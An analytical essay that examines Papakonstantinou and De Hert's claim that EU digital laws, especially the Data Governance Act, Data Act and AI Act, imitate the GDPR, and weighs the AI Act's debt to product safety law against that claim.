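# Papakonstantinou and De Hert on "GDPR mimesis" in the AI Act and other EU digital laws

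## What GDPR mimesis means and how the authors test for it

GDPR mimesis is the tendency of new EU laws on digital technology to imitate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, law professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, introduced the term in 2021. They use "mimesis" to mean simply imitation, leaving aside its meaning in art and philosophy.

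Papakonstantinou and De Hert were reacting to five large regulations on digital matters that the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed between November 2020 and February 2022. The Data Governance Act deals with data sharing through trusted intermediaries, the Digital Services Act with online services and platforms, the Digital Markets Act with fair competition in the digital sector, the Artificial Intelligence Act with AI systems, and the Data Act with access to data and its use. They noticed two other patterns in these texts. "Act-ification" is their word for giving digital regulations an official short title containing "Act", when most EU laws have only a number and a long description. "EU law brutality", which they do not mean literally, is their phrase for imposing new EU terms, procedures and agencies on national legal systems with little regard for how well they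 fit.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert developed the idea over several texts. In November 2020 they remarked on the "GDPR-feel" of the European Parliament's plan for an AI law. They set out the three forms of mimesis in *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, a post on the European Law Blog of 1 April 2021, some weeks before the Commission released its AI draft. A second post on the same blog, on 8 July 2021, discussed mimesis together with act-ification and brutality. *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022), an article in the journal Technology and Regulation, expanded the posts and introduced the explicit test. A Routledge book under the same main title followed in March 2024. Its chapters 5 to 7 cover mimesis itself, the data protection model behind it, and whether copying that model is useful.

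### The design that new laws imitate

An online shop that collects its customers' addresses is a "controller" under the GDPR because it decides why and how to use them. The firm that hosts the customer database for the shop is a "processor", each customer is a "data subject", and almost anything either firm does with the addresses is "processing". The GDPR attaches principles to these roles, such as that a controller should collect no more data than it needs for its purpose. It also gives data subjects rights, such as the right to see their data and to have errors corrected, and adds compliance tools, including impact assessments, notices of data breaches and controls on sending data outside the EU. In each country, an independent data protection authority enforces these rules and has no other job. A European Data Protection Board coordinates the national authorities.

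Little of this was new in 2016. The authors trace the design to the German state of Hesse, which passed a data protection act in 1970. Sweden, France and Germany adopted more or less the same scheme in the same decade, and most other member states did so in the 1980s. When the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, only Italy and Greece had no such law. The Directive mostly merged what member states were already doing. According to the 2021 post, its only new element was a body for cooperation among the national authorities, which later became the Board.

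The age of the GDPR's design complicates the test, because a new law may resemble the GDPR's predecessors more than the GDPR itself. The authors therefore refer to an EU data protection *acquis* (the EU's term for the accumulated law of a field), which the GDPR embodies in its most detailed form. They concede in the 2022 article that nobody has officially defined this acquis. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and the European Parliament have used the phrase, but only in passing. The authors therefore infer its content from the GDPR, and they openly state that the standard they use to test for imitation is their own reconstruction.

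### Three forms and an all-or-nothing rule

Each layer of the design has a corresponding form of mimesis. A law shows definitional mimesis if, like the GDPR, it creates a special set of roles in which a decision-maker affects passive recipients, directly or through intermediaries, by performing a specially defined act. It shows substantive mimesis if its content follows the GDPR's structure, with general principles, case-specific rights and compliance tools of the same kind. It shows institutional mimesis if it creates a new system of supervision, with national authorities and a European board above them.

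In 2022 the authors added a rule, absent from the 2021 post, that a law imitates the GDPR only if it shows all three forms. They argue convincingly that many unrelated EU laws define their own terms, and many create a public authority, so neither feature is evidence of copying unless it appears with the others.

The authors ask for "positive resemblance" in one passage and "striking resemblance" in another, but they do not say how much likeness is enough for either. In practice, they take a provision of the new law and look for its counterpart in the GDPR. They do not systematically check whether another EU law has a more similar provision, and a footnote sets aside partial resemblances to other EU laws.

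They also chose the laws, a choice they call "highly selective, if not arbitrary". The article's full sample includes EU cybersecurity law, but the authors never test it for mimesis. When they turn to brutality, they describe the NIS Directive, the EU's 2016 cybersecurity law, as having its own new definitions, its own procedures (such as duties to report incidents) and a new national authority to apply them. This is at least close to the three-part pattern, but the EU adopted the directive about ten weeks after the GDPR, and nobody in this debate describes it as a copy of the GDPR. The authors might answer that the resemblance is not striking enough, but that is hard to judge without a threshold.

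### The Data Governance Act

The Data Governance Act is the authors' main example. The Commission's draft of November 2020 had three parts: conditions for wider sharing of data among public and private bodies, a notification regime for companies that provide data-sharing services, and a voluntary register for organisations engaged in "data altruism", the donation of data for the common good. The authors find all three forms of mimesis in the draft in both 2021 and 2022, but not in the same places each time.

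The trouble starts with the cast. Both texts match the draft's new terms to GDPR roles, as follows:

| Draft Data Governance Act | GDPR match in the 2021 post | GDPR match in the 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Data subject | Controller |
| Data user | Controller | Data subject |
| Data sharing | Processing | Processing |

The authors swapped the two main roles between the two versions without mentioning it. In the GDPR, one of these roles is the party that decides, and the other is the person whose data are at stake. The 2021 version also fits poorly with its own conclusion. There the authors imagine a company as a "data holder", but a company cannot be a data subject.

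The draft itself probably caused some of the confusion. A leaked version defined a data holder as "a legal person or data subject" with the right to grant access to data under its control. MyData (2020), a group concerned with personal data, objected that this did not distinguish individuals from organisations. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Governance Act Proposal* recommended that lawmakers remove data subjects from the definition, and they did. In the final Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a data holder is a legal person, or a natural person who is not the data subject for the data in question.

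That wording favours the 2022 match for data holders, who now look much like controllers, but it doesn't support matching data users with data subjects. The final Act defines "permission" as giving data users the right to process non-personal data, so a data user is someone who processes data, while being a data subject involves no processing. The authors' 2021 match for data users was more accurate. Neither version works as a whole. The looser claim that the Act has a set of specially defined parties grouped around a specially defined activity is true, but it is also true of many laws that the GDPR did not influence.

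In March 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the draft Data Governance Act could create a parallel set of rules inconsistent with the GDPR. They singled out new terms such as "data holder" and "data user", according to CMS Law-Now's *EDPS & EDPB release joint opinion on the Data Governance Act* (2021). The Weizenbaum Institute also wanted the Act to use the GDPR's own terms as far as possible. These critics saw these terms as a departure from the GDPR, while Papakonstantinou and De Hert saw them as imitation. The two views are compatible if definitional mimesis means copying the arrangement of roles rather than the words, which seems to be what Papakonstantinou and De Hert mean. But that reading requires the Act's roles to match the GDPR's, and they do not match very closely.

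The evidence for substantive mimesis is better, though uneven. In 2022 the authors point to:

- principles for data-sharing services, which they compare with the GDPR's principles for processing;
- a system for permitted exports of data outside the EU;
- a register that organisations must keep internally, much like the GDPR's records of processing;
- heavy reliance on notifying the authorities.

The last item is odd because, as the authors themselves note, the GDPR abolished notification, which had been the norm under the 1995 Directive. If the drafters copied it from data protection law at all, they copied it from a version that the GDPR had replaced. Yuliya Miadzvetskaya, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, has examined the export rules more closely. Miadzvetskaya (2023), in *Data Governance Act*, compared them with the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad and found some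 similarities, but concluded that "the resemblance should not be overstated". The authors' 2021 list also included special rights for people who want to donate their data. The 2022 list for this Act omits those rights, which weakens the argument because rights are central to the scheme.

The article discusses institutions only briefly. The Data Governance Act requires national "competent authorities" and creates a European Data Innovation Board, and the authors call the parallels to the GDPR's system obvious. A year earlier they were more careful, writing that the Innovation Board's name recalls the European Data Protection Board but that the two bodies have little in common, since the Data Protection Board has legally binding powers and the Innovation Board is only a group of experts. The article does not discuss that difference. Even so, both laws place a board above national authorities,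 and this structural similarity is the best supported of the three forms of mimesis in the Data Governance Act.

### The Data Act

The authors discuss the Data Act in a single paragraph, based on the Commission's draft of February 2022, the only version they had. Data holders again resemble controllers, "data recipients" resemble processors, and users' rights correspond to those of data subjects. Each member state must designate a competent authority, and the Data Innovation Board is to help where needed. The Data Act therefore meets the authors' test for GDPR mimesis, since all three forms are present.

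They add that the likeness is "perhaps inevitable", because a law on access to data will necessarily cover personal data too. This concession matters more than they acknowledge, because laws that overlap in subject matter will resemble each other somewhat even without imitation, and the test cannot separate the effect of overlap from that of imitation.

The comparison of rights also needs qualifying, because a data subject is always an individual, while a "user" under the Data Act proposal could be a company. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022) pointed out that when a business invokes the right to data portability, the right to obtain data and pass them on, it is enforcing a commercial obligation on the manufacturer to hand over data. The authors' test records that the draft gave users a right of the same form as one in the GDPR, but not that in many cases the right had a different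 kind of holder and a different purpose.

### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

In 2021 the authors presented the two drafts as counterexamples and wrote that "not a trace" of the data protection scheme appears in them. In 2022 they still found no definitional or substantive mimesis in either, but they now found that supervision under the Digital Services Act "fully qualifies" as institutional mimesis. Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, a European Board for Digital Services sits above the coordinators, and a version of the GDPR's "one-stop shop" lets a company active in several countries deal mainly with one national authority.

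The observation is sound, and better than the one it replaced. The authors could have pointed to these institutions in the first post, since they were already in the Commission's draft of December 2020. But their verdict that the two laws show "partial" GDPR mimesis does not follow, because under their own rule one form out of three does not count as mimesis. They introduced that rule because a new authority alone proves little, and they used it to disregard partial resemblances to other EU laws, yet they count a partial resemblance to the GDPR.

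The evidence on the Digital Markets Act is even weaker. Papakonstantinou and De Hert examine it together with the Digital Services Act and apply the "partial" verdict to both, but every institution they cite belongs to the Digital Services Act.

One could repair the test by dropping the all-or-nothing rule and reporting the degree of each form separately. Later work has moved in roughly that direction. *Post-GDPR lawmaking in the Digital Data Society* (2023), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, examines whether lawmakers integrated, denied or mimicked the GDPR in each new data law. Fiorentini (2025), in *Rethinking the Institutional Framework for the EU Data Regulations*, describes the governance of the Data Governance Act and the Data Act as "selective" mimesis. The drawback of measuring by degree is that almost any EU law with a supervisory authority would show some degree of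 mimesis.

### Why some laws copy and others do not

The authors offer two explanations, one for each group of laws. The GDPR serves the fundamental right to data protection, mainly through prevention. In their view, the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the draft AI Act also aim to protect individuals, and lawmakers with that aim turn to the GDPR because it is the best-known model. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act regulate services and build on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which had lasted for twenty years. Their definitions and rules follow that directive because of path dependency, the tendency of a new law to keep the design of the one it replaces or extends.

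The first explanation fits the Data Governance Act badly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) gives the Act's aim as fostering "the availability of data for use" by increasing trust in data intermediaries, and treats protection as a means to that trust. By contrast, Papakonstantinou and De Hert say that the main concern of these laws is to protect individuals, not to foster innovation or enlarge the market. A protective aim also doesn't cleanly separate the two groups of laws, since Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe the objective of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as protecting consumers and giving sellers legal certainty.

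Path dependency has its own gap, because having a predecessor was evidently not enough to determine the design of the Data Governance Act. That predecessor was the Open Data Directive of 2019, which covers the re-use of public-sector information. The authors note in a footnote that lawmakers could have extended or even replicated the Directive, but instead chose new definitions that ignored the actors in it.

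The Digital Services Act suggests a simpler explanation, which the authors come close to giving, that lawmakers borrow from the GDPR wherever the older law has no relevant rules, whether or not the new law exists mainly to protect individuals. The Act's drafters followed the e-Commerce Directive where it had rules they could use. That directive had no enforcement mechanism, and the authors say the drafters took their inspiration for one directly from the GDPR. The same explanation would also cover the Data Governance Act's rules on data-sharing companies, since the older directive on public-sector information probably contained little on that subject.

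## What the AI Act takes from the GDPR and what it takes from product safety law

The AI Act is a harder case for Papakonstantinou and De Hert than the data laws, because its drafters had a second detailed model in product safety law. Since 1985 the EU has regulated lifts, toys, medical devices and many other goods through a common scheme, now called the New Legislative Framework. A manufacturer checks its product against safety requirements in the law, a step known as conformity assessment, then puts the CE mark on it and may sell it anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities look for dangerous products already on sale. If drafters borrow from the GDPR mainly where the older law has no relevant rules, the AI Act should take little from the GDPR on subjects that product safety law covers, and more on the rest.

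### Parliament's proposal of October 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on AI, and drafted the regulation on ethical principles that it wanted. In their April 2021 post on the European Law Blog, Papakonstantinou and De Hert matched the "user", "developer" and "deployer" in Article 4 of that draft with the GDPR's data subject, controller and processor. They also found that the principles in Article 5 closely follow the GDPR's.

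The match between deployer and processor is doubtful. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, but a hospital that deploys a diagnostic system does not act for the company that developed it. The compliance tools match the GDPR more closely. Parliament wanted risk assessments (Article 14), which resemble the GDPR's data protection impact assessments, and compliance assessments (Article 15), which Papakonstantinou and De Hert compare with the GDPR's duty to consult the authority before especially risky processing. They describe these tools as "akin to institutional mimesis", although their 2022 article places compliance tools under substantive mimesis. As for actual institutions, Parliament called for national supervisory authorities (Article 18) but only left room for a European board (Article 20).

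The Commission had a GDPR-like text in front of it but took product safety law as its template. Its own expert group on AI had also recommended an approach built on principles and rights, as Almada (2025) recounts in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*. Almada, a legal researcher at the University of Luxembourg, sees two advantages in the Commission's choice: authorities with decades of experience could enforce the law, and manufacturers around the world already followed the EU's product rules.

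### The Commission's draft of April 2021

Papakonstantinou and De Hert nevertheless find all three forms of mimesis in the Commission's draft. For the definitional form, they treat the "provider", who develops an AI system, as the decision-maker. The provider affects the "users", who are passive recipients, either directly or through importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The special act that connects provider and users is the use of an AI system.

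This match is wrong because the draft's users are not passive. Article 3(4) defined a user as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", and excluded personal, non-professional use. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants is a user, but the applicants are not. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made this point in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* about the draft's ban on social scoring by public bodies, where the users are "the authorities, rather than the citizens".

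Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede in a footnote that users, unlike data subjects, receive no rights, and they call this a "most notable difference" from the GDPR. Users receive none because they were among the parties the draft regulated. Job applicants had no role in the draft. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticized this omission as a "blind spot" in June 2021, according to Kaminski and Selbst in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, which the Berkeley Technology Law Journal posted in March 2026.

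One of Papakonstantinou and De Hert's examples of substantive mimesis counts against their reading of "user". They cite Article 3(4) of the draft AI Act as a copy of the GDPR's household exemption, which frees people from a controller's duties when they handle data for purely personal purposes, such as keeping an address book. The comparison is good, since the draft likewise freed people from a user's duties when they used AI at home, but it makes the user the counterpart of the GDPR's controller.

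Most of Papakonstantinou and De Hert's other examples resemble product safety law at least as closely as they resemble the GDPR. The table compares the main features of the draft and final Act with both models. Its numbers for the final Act come from the 2024 text and don't reflect the Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments.

| Feature | 2021 draft | 2024 Act | Nearest GDPR rule | Nearest product safety rule |
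|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the system | Art. 3(2), provider | Art. 3(3), provider | None | Manufacturer |
| Professional user | Art. 3(4), user | Art. 3(4), deployer | Controller, Art. 4(7) | None in the general framework |
| Documents that prove compliance | Arts. 23, 26(5) | Arts. 18, 21 | Accountability, Art. 5(2) | Manufacturers' and importers' duty to show conformity |
| Registration | Arts. 51, 60 | Arts. 49, 71 | Internal records, Art. 30 | Medical device database |
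| Representative in the EU | Art. 25 | Art. 22 | Art. 27 | Authorised representative |
| National authorities | Art. 59 | Art. 70 | Art. 51 | Market surveillance authorities |
| European board | Art. 56 | Art. 65 | Art. 68 | Union Product Compliance Network |
| Impact assessment by the professional user | None | Art. 27 | Art. 35 | None |
| Explanation for the person affected | None | Art. 86 | Arts. 15(1)(h), 22 | None |

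Papakonstantinou and De Hert consider accountability perhaps their most important example. Under the GDPR, a controller must follow the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. They cite Articles 23 and 26(5) of the draft AI Act as its version of this principle. Those articles obliged providers and importers to give authorities, on request, the documents that demonstrate conformity. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the draft's wording comes from a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product safety laws. These two duties are an example, since the decision already required manufacturers and importers to hand over the documents needed to demonstrate conformity when a national authority made a reasoned request.

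Declarations of conformity (Article 48 of the draft) also come from product safety law. They are a manufacturer's own signed statement that its product meets the rules. Papakonstantinou and De Hert list them as a certification mechanism in the GDPR's style, but GDPR certification comes from an outside body or an authority. The codes of conduct in Article 69 are closer to the GDPR, which also encourages such codes.

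Authorised representatives are a standard role in product safety law too. Papakonstantinou and De Hert stress that the draft made non-EU companies appoint one, as the GDPR does. The 2008 decision did leave the choice to the manufacturer, which supports their argument, but the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also makes the appointment compulsory. Registration is a weaker example of borrowing from the GDPR, because the draft required providers to enter most high-risk systems in a public EU database and the GDPR has no such register.

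### The product safety objection and footnote 81

These matches support a broader objection, that the Act is at its core a product safety law. Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, law professors at Colorado and UCLA, argue that the Act treats AI systems like elevators or children's toys when it could have treated them as bureaucratic systems for making decisions. Companies that provide AI for hiring, education or credit scoring may certify their own systems. The law presumes that they comply if they follow technical standards that the private bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request and the EU then recognises. A 2025 post on the University of Oxford's law blogs adds that the obligations that "bite hardest" are those an auditor can check, such as quality systems and technical documentation.

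Papakonstantinou and De Hert anticipated this objection. In footnote 81 of the 2022 article, they accept that the draft has "external similarities" with the New Legislative Framework, as the Commission acknowledged, but maintain that "the GDPR rights-based approach is unmissable". As evidence, they say that the framework does not burden companies with a principle of accountability or oblige enforcement authorities to be "impartial and objective", and that its Union Product Compliance Network does not resemble the AI Board "in any way".

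Papakonstantinou and De Hert's evidence is weak. The 2008 decision counts against their claim about accountability. The decision states no general principle by that name, but neither do the two articles of the draft that they cite. Their claim about impartiality is mistaken, since the EU's 2008 regulation on market surveillance already required authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias".

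The point about the Board is more convincing. Its name and its place above national authorities resemble those of the European Data Protection Board. But the Network, which the EU created in 2019, also brings national authorities and the Commission together, so "in any way" is too strong. The Board also has weaker powers than the Data Protection Board, which can take binding decisions as well as issue guidance. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the Board's guidance would be only advisory.

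The appeal to a rights-based approach is the hardest part of the footnote to defend, because Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede in the next footnote that the draft gave users no rights, and it gave none to anyone else either. The draft did aim to protect fundamental rights, and Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, accordingly call the Act a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and fundamental rights protection. That describes it better than either "product safety law" or "GDPR imitation" does. But fundamental rights protection is much wider than the GDPR. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers non-discrimination, fair trials, free expression and much else, so a law can draw on that tradition without copying the GDPR.

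In another footnote, Papakonstantinou and De Hert see "obvious influences" on the draft's enforcement procedures from a 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer protection authorities. They also cite Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius for the similarity between the ban on manipulative AI and an older directive on unfair commercial practices. They set both aside as partial resemblances. But if consumer law shaped the enforcement procedures, the case for institutional mimesis depends almost entirely on the Board.

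### The three-part test applied to the final Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, two years after Papakonstantinou and De Hert's article, so the conclusions in this section apply their test but are not their findings.

The final Act's definitions are closer to the GDPR's than the draft's were. It renames the user a "deployer" and, in Article 86, gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. A rejected job applicant may therefore be entitled to an explanation from the employer, whose role resembles that of a controller under the GDPR. But the Act still puts most of its duties on the provider, who has no counterpart in the GDPR. For example, a company that sells hiring software without handling any applicant's data is neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR.

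The best evidence of substantive borrowing comes from two provisions added in the final Act. One is the right to an explanation, and the other is a duty for some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system (Article 27). Kaminski and Selbst trace both to the joint opinion of June 2021, in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for a right to explanation and objected that only providers had to deal with risk. The case for GDPR influence therefore rests on requests from data protection bodies as well as on resemblance. Kaminski and Selbst classify both provisions as ad hoc additions that do not fit the product safety framework, which supports the idea that lawmakers turn to the GDPR where product safety law has a gap.

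The Act's institutions draw on both the GDPR and product safety law. Article 70 requires each country to have at least one market surveillance authority and one "notifying authority", which approves the private bodies that certify products. Both roles come from product safety law. A country may give them to an existing agency, and Kaminski and Selbst report that some countries have chosen their data protection authority as the market surveillance authority. Article 65 keeps the Board, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, a member in the draft, is now only an observer. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This arrangement follows neither the GDPR nor product safety law, since both rely mainly on national authorities.

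The final Act fails the all-or-nothing test under a strict reading of the definitional form, which requires the central regulated party to have a GDPR counterpart. It passes if the form requires only that one party decides and another bears the consequences, but a great many other laws would also pass on that reading.

### Two ways of dealing with risk

The AI Act looks like a descendant of the GDPR because both adjust their duties to risk, but they assign the judgement of risk to different people. Under the GDPR, the controller judges the risk case by case. An employer that wants to rank job applicants with software, for example, must consider whether this is likely to create a high risk for them. If so, Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, in which the employer describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and plans measures against the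 risks. If a high risk would remain, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The GDPR names a few situations that always require an assessment, including far-reaching decisions based on automated profiling, but it leaves most of the judgement to the controller.

Under the AI Act, the legislature makes the main judgement about risk. Article 5 bans some practices, and Article 6 and two annexes list the uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment. Most other systems face few duties. Almada cites a Commission estimate that the high-risk rules will cover 5 to 15 percent of AI systems. Almada notes that this top-down approach distinguishes the Act from other EU laws on digital technology.

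A provider may still judge that a particular system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document and register that decision. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not derive the AI Act's risk tiers from the GDPR. They mention high-risk classification only in their discussion of brutality, as an example of a new procedure. Citing the tiers as evidence of GDPR mimesis is a different argument from theirs.

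Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and likely misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". This overlaps with a data protection impact assessment, in which a controller assesses its own plan to process particular people's data. But the provider usually does its assessment once for a product that many customers will use, without knowing the circumstances of each.

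The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is much closer to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Before first using the system, the deployer identifies the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, and plans what to do if those harms occur. The deployer need not repeat any point it has already covered in its data protection impact assessment.

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and the GDPR's data protection impact assessment differ in who must carry them out. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI, though the chain will probably need a data protection impact assessment. Article 27 also doesn't require deployers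 to assess whether using the system is necessary or proportionate. But they must normally report the results to the market surveillance authority, while a controller under the GDPR must contact its authority only if a high risk remains.

Product safety methods may not be adequate for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst observe that product regulation accepts some level of harm, while under EU fundamental rights law, the question is normally whether someone has violated a right, not how much measurable harm followed. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) also describes methods for managing risks to fundamental rights as immature compared with those for health and safety.

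### Fines

Papakonstantinou and De Hert mention fines only in passing and miss the chance to use them as evidence of mimesis. The fines in the Commission's draft are among the clearest signs of borrowing from the GDPR. The AI Act and the GDPR both set each maximum fine as a fixed sum or a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies.

| Law | Highest maximum | Middle maximum | Lowest maximum |
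|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 83 | €20 million or 4% | None | €10 million or 2% |
| AI Act draft, Art. 71 | €30 million or 6% | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% |
| AI Act, Art. 99 | €35 million or 7% | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
| AI Act, Art. 101 (general-purpose models) | €15 million or 3% | None | None |

The draft's two lower levels of fines were the same as the GDPR's two levels, and the Commission added a higher one for the worst breaches, such as using a banned system. Lawmakers changed all the figures during the negotiations. The final Act sets maximum fines of 7 percent for breaching the bans, 3 percent for breaching most other duties, and 1 percent for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

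EU fines based on turnover predate the GDPR. The EU's first competition regulation, from 1962, let the Commission fine companies up to 10 percent of their turnover, and its 2003 successor keeps that ceiling. The GDPR's recital on fines refers to competition law for the meaning of an "undertaking", the business whose turnover counts. The 2003 regulation also caps fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information at 1 percent of turnover. The final AI Act uses the same percentage, though that may be a coincidence.

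So the general method comes from competition law, while the draft's figures very probably came from the GDPR. They could not have come from the New Legislative Framework, which leaves the level of penalties to national law.

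## Why the authors think copying is a mistake, and the replies

Papakonstantinou and De Hert twice asked whether it makes sense for EU lawmakers to copy a model that has worked well. They answered "Yes and no" in their European Law Blog post of April 2021 and "Arguably, it does not" in their 2022 article.

The article differs from the 2021 post more in tone than in conclusion, because the post already ended by calling mimesis "ultimately a bad thing". But the article drops several concessions the authors made in the post: that new definitions may be unavoidable in technology law, that similar substantive rules may give people continuity of protection, and that ours may simply be "an age of complexity".

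Papakonstantinou and De Hert take a milder view of copying at the end of the 2022 article, where they describe mimesis as a sign of confidence in a successful EU model and call for further study of whether the GDPR system is "indeed worthy of replication". They can leave that question open and still condemn copying, because most of their reasons concern the side effects of having several similar laws, which would arise even if the GDPR were excellent.

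### One company with several roles

The authors' main practical objection is complexity. A company that is already a "controller" or "processor" under the GDPR could also become a "data holder" under the Data Governance Act and a "developer" under the AI Act. (The last term comes from Parliament's 2020 text. The Commission's draft uses "provider" instead.) Duties under different laws could also overlap, as the security rules in the GDPR and EU cybersecurity law already do. The authors write that consistency "would be substantially hampered", though, following the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, they wonder whether it was ever an aim of EU law. They worry less about this when they discuss brutality, suggesting that doctrinal consistency may be overrated in regulating technology, as long as EU law does not break the basics of national legal systems.

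A simple example shows how much complexity there is and why. Suppose a private company builds a CV-scoring tool, uses it for its own hiring, and rejects an applicant with a low score. Under the GDPR, the company is the controller. Under the AI Act, it is a provider because it developed the tool and put it into service under its own name. It is also a deployer because it uses the tool professionally.

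Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, compared the duties under the two laws. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, pairs many of the same articles. For the hiring company, the main duties are as follows:

| Task | As GDPR controller | As AI Act provider | As AI Act deployer |
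|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for use | Find a legal basis (Art. 6) | Conformity assessment, CE marking, registration (Arts. 43, 48, 49) | Follow the instructions for use (Art. 26(1)) |
| Assess risks | Data protection impact assessment (Art. 35) | Risk management system (Art. 9) | None for most private employers (Art. 27) |
| Inform applicants | Arts. 13–15 | None | Art. 26(11) |
| Keep records | Record of processing (Art. 30) | Technical documentation and automatic logging (Arts. 11, 12) | Keep the logs (Art. 26(6)) |
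| Keep humans involved | Limits on fully automated decisions (Art. 22) | Design the tool for human oversight (Art. 14) | Assign competent people to oversee it (Art. 26(2)) |
| Keep the system secure | Art. 32 | Art. 15 | No separate rule |

Papakonstantinou and De Hert are right that one company can have several roles with overlapping duties, but it is much less clear that copying caused this. Most of the additional work falls on the company as provider, a role that comes from product safety law and has no counterpart in the GDPR. An original AI law would also have given the company a new role. Closer copying might have helped, for instance if the AI Act had placed its duties on the "controller" and accepted a single risk assessment for both laws.

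Graux and colleagues also trace much of the friction to differences between the two laws. The laws determine "high risk" differently, so a system may be high-risk under one but not the other. They say this results from "two different regulatory logics" and is not strictly a legal inconsistency. They warn that harmonising the laws could weaken the distinct protection each gives.

Graux and colleagues identify a more serious conflict over sensitive data. The company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The GDPR prohibits this use unless one of its own exceptions applies, and Graux and colleagues say that Article 10(5) does not provide one. The company could face pressure to test for bias with data that it has trouble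 using lawfully.

In another, less convincing example, Graux and colleagues worry that people will ask a company to erase personal data that the AI Act requires it to keep in logs. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where EU law makes the company keep the data. Their concern is better founded for data absorbed into a trained model, where erasing one person's information may be technically infeasible.

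Graux and colleagues also give the example of a software firm that sells a recruitment tool to a public employer. If the firm later changes the tool substantially, it must revisit its conformity assessment. It is unclear whether the employer must then repeat its own assessments because of a change it did not make and may not understand. A company that builds its own tool mostly avoids this problem because it knows what it has changed. Two companies with one role each may therefore have more trouble than the single company with many roles that Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe.

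### Attempts to reduce the overlap

In the short term, Graux and colleagues recommend joint guidance from the European Data Protection Board and the AI Office, with standard templates for impact assessments. In the long term, the EU would ideally agree on common principles for all digital regulation, and then pass laws on broad subjects such as fundamental rights and competition. There would be no separate AI Act or Data Act, and preferably one digital regulator in each country. They admit that this ideal is naive in the short and even the medium term.

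Graux and colleagues think the EU drafted its digital laws "in relative isolation", and they want the laws to share more of their structure. Papakonstantinou and De Hert ended their 2021 post with nearly the opposite advice, that any new EU initiative "will have to create a story of its own". Following that advice would probably add complexity, since companies would have to learn another set of terms and procedures for each original scheme.

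In November 2025 the Commission proposed a more modest simplification called the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

Only the part on the AI Act is known to have become law. Parliament and the Council adopted it in mid-2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. The rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the ALFIE research project, reports that the regulation also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations and extends the bans to harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes.

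These changes give the hiring company more time, but it will still be a controller, a provider and a deployer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The reasons for the delay also provide little evidence against imitating the GDPR. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that high-risk systems need, which belong to the product safety side of the Act. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026.

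The GDPR amendments were still a proposal in March 2026. One would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent. Another would create an exception for sensitive data in AI development, which might help the hiring company if it trained its tool on old applications that reveal health or ethnicity. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, supports an exception but thinks the draft is too broad, because a company could be allowed to use sensitive data merely by choosing AI over ordinary software. The amendments would help the company by relaxing the GDPR, but they would not change its roles.

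### More agencies

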